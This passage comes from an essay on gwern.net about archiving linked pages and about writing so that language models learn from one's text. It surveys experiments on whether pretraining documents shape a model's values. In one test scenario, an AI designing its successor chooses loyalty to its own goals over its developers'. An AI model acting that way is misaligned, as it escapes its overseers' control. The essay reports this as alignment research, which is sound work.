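Copyright is the reason for this caution. Gwern can put his own essays in the public domain, but not other people's articles. He reports only one takedown notice under US copyright law, from a local newspaper. This suggests that few owners notice or care, but it doesn't show that he has a right to host the copies.

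Outside archives are still the fallback, and they have become less dependable. The About page lists WebCite among the site's safeguards, but in *Wikipedia Archive Bot* Gwern describes the service as largely defunct. Wikipedia's editors have debated what to do with their many links to another service, archive.today, after a dispute over whether those links drew readers into an attack on a blog. The blog's author recounts this in *archive.yesterday*.

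Gwern considers the Internet Archive "dangerously rickety", with too little money and too few backups. He also blames its managers for provoking publishers in 2020 by removing the limits on lending scanned books, which led to a lawsuit that the Archive lost.

Since then, publishers have begun to restrict the Wayback Machine because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from it. In January 2026, Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* listed *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and the *Financial Times* among those blocking or limiting access. By May, Nieman Lab had counted more than 340 local news sites in the United States doing the same, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. A writer who discovers a dead news link in ten years may find that no public archive saved the article. That is another reason to copy pages early, but publishers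 can make that harder too. If a server blocks Gwern's script, he has to make the snapshot by hand.

### Who copied the archiving

Few writers seem to have gone this far. *About this site*, on dbohdan.com, names gwern.net as the site's biggest influence and lists link archiving among the features borrowed from it. Gavin Leech, who also uses the term "long content", wrote a script called *rotgone* that replaces fragile links with links to the Internet Archive. He found Gwern's *archiver* just after starting and called it the "complete solution", but finished his own script anyway. Leech's approach takes much less work, but it relies on the Internet Archive, which Gwern warns against depending on. Leech's *Little technologies in this site* still lists Gwern's archiver under "To implement".

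## Writing for language models

Gwern's About page names his future self as the site's reader. The idea of writing for AI, or publishing partly so that language models will learn from the text, appears only in his later texts. The main one is a comment he posted on LessWrong in 2024 and republished as *You Should Write More Online*. It addresses people tempted to keep their writing offline, out of AI companies' reach. Gwern thinks they are erasing their facts, values and preferences from the future, and says he would pay to have gwern.net included in training corpora. In The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* (2025), Dan Kagan-Kans traces all serious discussion of writing for AI back to Gwern.

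### From web page to model

A page can influence a chatbot's answers by two routes, and training is the slower one. Programs called crawlers copy web pages in bulk, and developers filter the text. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), for example, used a public collection whose makers had filtered Common Crawl's pages for quality and removed duplicates. The filtered text becomes the training corpus, which the model learns to predict one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The developer then turns this text predictor into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on sample conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers.

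The faster route is a web search. When someone asks a question, the chatbot looks up the page and works from its current text. This matters a lot for a page under constant revision. A model trained on the 2013 versions of Gwern's n-back pages would have learned his earlier, milder verdict, and would need another round of training to learn his later corrections.

Gwern publishes the plain source text of each page, although he suspects that developers train only on the finished HTML. He also uploads his code to GitHub with long explanations and examples, so that models get better at the kind of work he wants from them. However, he asks bots to stay out of his snapshots of other people's pages.

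Gwern has also written a style guide, *Manual of Style*, which he describes as "intended primarily for third-parties like LLMs" (large language models). It covers spelling, citations, page structure and code, and allows AI-generated text only if a person has thoroughly polished and labelled that text. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), he calls the guide an experiment in having a model read an author's work and extract the rules for writing like that author. The guide could be useful even if no developer trains on it, because anyone can paste it into a prompt.

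In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes three goals people have when they write for AI: to pass their knowledge on to models, to shift models toward their beliefs, or to leave enough of themselves behind for a future AI to recreate them.

### Teaching models what one knows

Alexander finds that GPT sometimes answers his questions by referring him to his own old posts. If it does the same for the next thousand people who ask, he will count that as good work. But he expects the benefit to last only a few years, until AIs can review the evidence as well as he can.

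The economist Tyler Cowen is more enthusiastic about writing for language models. In his January 2025 Bloomberg column, *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, he says he already uses language models at least ten times as much as Google. He argues that if other people do the same, a writer whose work changes the models' answers even slightly will gain influence. He recommends making writing meant for the models free to read.

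The software engineer Sean Goedecke takes a narrower position in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*. He wants his ideas about engineering to reach engineers, and does not mind whether they get them from his site or from a chatbot. He advises writing more and avoiding paywalls and pages that need JavaScript to display their text. He sees no reason to change one's writing style.

Cowen and Goedecke disagree about whether writers should be nice to models. Cowen thinks they should, because models may have absorbed human habits of returning favours, though he admits this is conjecture. Goedecke compares this to being nice to Google in the hope of a higher ranking. He is probably right about training, because a model does not choose which pages it learns from.

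A single page is a weak way to teach a language model a fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) added invented facts to the training text of small models, varied how often each fact appeared, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 appearances and levelled off at around 1,000. The models had 360 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Commercial models are far larger and can learn from fewer repetitions, but they also train on more text.

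Wei and colleagues measured how corpus size affects memorization by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. How well the models memorized a text depended on its frequency relative to the whole corpus, and they could forget it if it did not recur later in training. Gwern's total of 4.38 million words in late 2022 is nearly 6 million tokens, at the usual rate of four tokens to three words. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size Wei and colleagues give for Meta's Llama 3, that is about one token in 2.6 million.

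Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated how much model size and the amount of writing on a topic each matter. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ).

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The other Greek letters are fitted constants. The formula explains 60 percent of the variation in quality. On the steep part of the curve, a tenfold increase in works on a topic adds about 0.08 to the score, while a tenfold increase in model size adds about 0.22 in the Llama family.

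If that slope holds for small changes, one more work on a topic that already has 1,000 adds 0.08 × log₁₀(1.001), or about 0.00003. On a topic with only ten works, it adds about 0.003. The calculation is rough because the formula describes a correlation and counts academic works instead of web pages. Still, it suggests that an author contributes most by writing on neglected subjects, and that even there a larger model will help more than another essay.

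In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers trained existing models further on new documents. The best predictor of whether a model learned new facts about a subject was how often the original training data had mentioned it. Models learned little or nothing about rare subjects, and they never learned some facts at all. A model is therefore least likely to learn from a page about a neglected subject, where a good page would be most useful.

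*Facts in Stats* (2025) summarizes earlier work showing that models need to be trained on a fact in varied wording. Filters also often remove exact duplicates, so copying the page many times is not an easy solution. Gwern's public-domain licence therefore helps less with training than with preservation. It helps when other people discuss the idea in their own words. Goedecke points out that training data contains far more discussion of well-known posts than text from the posts themselves. When asked about the thankless coordination that holds a team together, GPT-5 uses the term "glue work", which Tanya Reilly popularized in a talk.

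Cowen, Alexander and Gwern already have readers who quote them and argue with them. For a writer without such an audience, the better hope is that a chatbot will find the page by searching.

### Changing what models value

Gwern wants his writing to influence the values of language models as well as pass on facts. He told Patel, "By writing, you are voting on the future of the Shoggoth". The shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is AI researchers' joking name for a language model. In Gwern's view, values that nobody has put into text do not exist for an AI. He thinks people outside the leading laboratories and a handful of key positions have almost no other way to influence AI. The comment adds that developers increasingly train models on text that earlier models produced, so text included early may affect all the models that follow.

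Alexander doubts that writing for AI will have much influence. He expects companies to settle sensitive matters such as religion in post-training, whatever the corpus contains. If they don't, and the AI averages everything it has read, his essay on atheism will count for very little against all the older writing. If the AI instead thinks the question through for itself, a superintelligence will soon get far beyond anything he could tell it. Writing for AI works only in some middle case, and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would produce one. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher at Missing Measures, similarly told Kagan-Kans that if smarter AIs rely less on their training data, writers will have a "rather uninspiring amount of influence".

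Since then, several groups have tested whether text about AI changes how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each giving an AI a choice between a good option and a tempting bad one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the designing AI's own.

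The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45 percent of the time on the main set of questions. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31 percent. Adding synthetic documents about AIs that behave well, which made up about 1 percent of the tokens, reduced it to 9 percent. The difference remained after post-training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34 percent of the time and the model trained with the added documents 9 percent.

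The drop from 45 to 31 percent is the best evidence for Gwern's view, because it suggests that what people publish about AI does collectively affect models. But the synthetic documents totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, more than 900 times as much text as gwern.net had in 2022. The researchers generated roughly 2,800 documents for each scenario in the main set. They also tried fiction, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents that directly described how an AI should act.

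Heavier post-training can erase most of the effect. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same kind of documents on a model similar to its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, then trained both to reason about mathematics and code. A small gap between the copies remained on multiple-choice questions. In more realistic conversations, they mostly behaved alike, and in tests where they acted as agents, neither differed significantly on average from a model trained without such documents.

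Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a little post-training can override what a model learned from earlier text. They invented a trading world in which a model sends out ships, and trained the model on 190 million tokens about a charter that puts fairness before profit. They then showed it 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the profitable one. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 percent, but in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

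In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. The documents totaled about 5 million tokens, roughly as much as a single prolific author might write. The model scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The comparison is uneven because the second model was trained on far fewer relevant tokens, and the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The first model was also trained on the documents all together, whereas a blogger's posts are scattered among trillions of other tokens.

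Anthropic reports a more lasting effect from training Claude on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on model-written documents about Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote. These texts improved Claude's behaviour, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. But Anthropic chose both the texts and the later training, which fits Goedecke's prediction that if text can shape a model's character, AI companies will take control of it.

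On balance, the experiments support Alexander's first objection. Text can shift a model's values, but mostly when post-training reinforces the shift or doesn't address those values. An outside author therefore has the best chance of influencing a model on questions that its developers ignore. None of the experiments tested whether an individual writer had changed a commercial model.

Alexander also doubts he should want a vote. He thinks an AI would already need sound ideas about freedom and fairness before it considered consulting anybody, and he does not want to impose his other tastes on his descendants. He can imagine an AI that polls everyone, living and dead, on a few open moral questions, but he could leave a short list of opinions for that instead of a life's writing.

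### Being recreated, and being recognized

Cowen tells writers who want intellectual immortality that AI is probably their best chance. A grandchild could ask a model what the writer thought, without paging through old books. He advises writers to cover many subjects, and to write about what upsets them and what they treasure. Gwern thinks a future AI could recover a person's stable traits from almost any large body of their writing. It could not recover details people ordinarily forget, such as their mood on a particular day or their opinion of a film, unless they wrote them down.

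Gwern believes something like this has already begun. He says current models have a "Gwern" persona, a kind of mentor that tends to appear when a conversation turns to the nature of language models. The pseudonymous researcher Janus traces this persona to Gwern's early, sympathetic writing about GPT-3. As a contrasting example, Gwern cites the journalist Kevin Roose, who published his unsettling conversation with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney. According to Gwern, later models dislike Roose because of it. Both examples are anecdotes, and Gwern does not report a systematic test of either.

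Alexander has no practical objection to being modelled, but says it "gives me the creeps". When AIs imitate his style, they reproduce the quirks he hates most. He thinks a superintelligence that could improve on the imitation should use whatever good things the style was pointing at and drop the rest. He also doubts that the result would be him, since many people share similar opinions and ways of writing. Gwern's advice to record passing feelings and memories partly answers this doubt, because such details differ between people whose writing is otherwise similar. It does not settle whether a copy with the right details is the same person.

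The traces authors leave in their writing that would help an AI recreate them also help it identify them. Gwern acknowledges this drawback at the start of his comment. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, can link anonymous texts to a known writer, and he says language models can already recognize his own anonymous comments. He gives no success rate, and an author with millions of words online is easier to identify than most. Someone less prolific may be safer for now, but a better model could later identify text published today.

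Gwern still thinks people should write. He believes they are too cautious because the threats come before the rewards. His argument suits someone who wants to be known under one lasting pseudonym, but it is much weaker for someone whose safety depends on keeping two identities apart. Deleting a post may not protect that person once a developer has trained a model on it.

### The 2024 rule and the work of compiling

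The same expectations about AI led Gwern to his 2024 rule for choosing projects, which conflicts with his original method. Under the rule, a project has to be enjoyable, need a human, or record something not yet written down, such as a preference. As he put it, "the AI cannot eat ice cream for you". He thought many other projects would be useful for two or three years at best before an AI could do them.

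Long content was supposed to get people to take on jobs that were too big or too tedious. Under the new rule, they should leave the tedious ones to a machine. An author could still write a page like the dual n-back FAQ, but only if they like gathering studies. Gwern says he loves rabbit holes more than anything else, so he will often meet that condition, but someone who compiles studies out of duty would have to stop.

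How much that would matter depends on how well AI can review a literature. The results of Smith and colleagues suggest that a model working from memory would do worst on obscure subjects, which is where a human compiler adds the most. But a model that can search the web relies less on memory, so the human compiler's advantage may not last.

The rule also overlooks that compiling can bring out unpublished information. Researchers sent Gwern unpublished figures for the n-back meta-analysis, and Christin rechecked the Silk Road data after Gwern questioned it. The rule favours such information but discourages the patient work that led to both exchanges.

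A newly recorded preference may appear on only one page, and the experiments on recall suggest that a model is unlikely to learn it from a single appearance. Giving the text directly to the model is more promising. Gwern has proposed teaching models to interview people about their psychology so that the models can adapt to them. A chatbot can also look up a page that describes what its author likes, though this will work in 2070 only if the page is still online.
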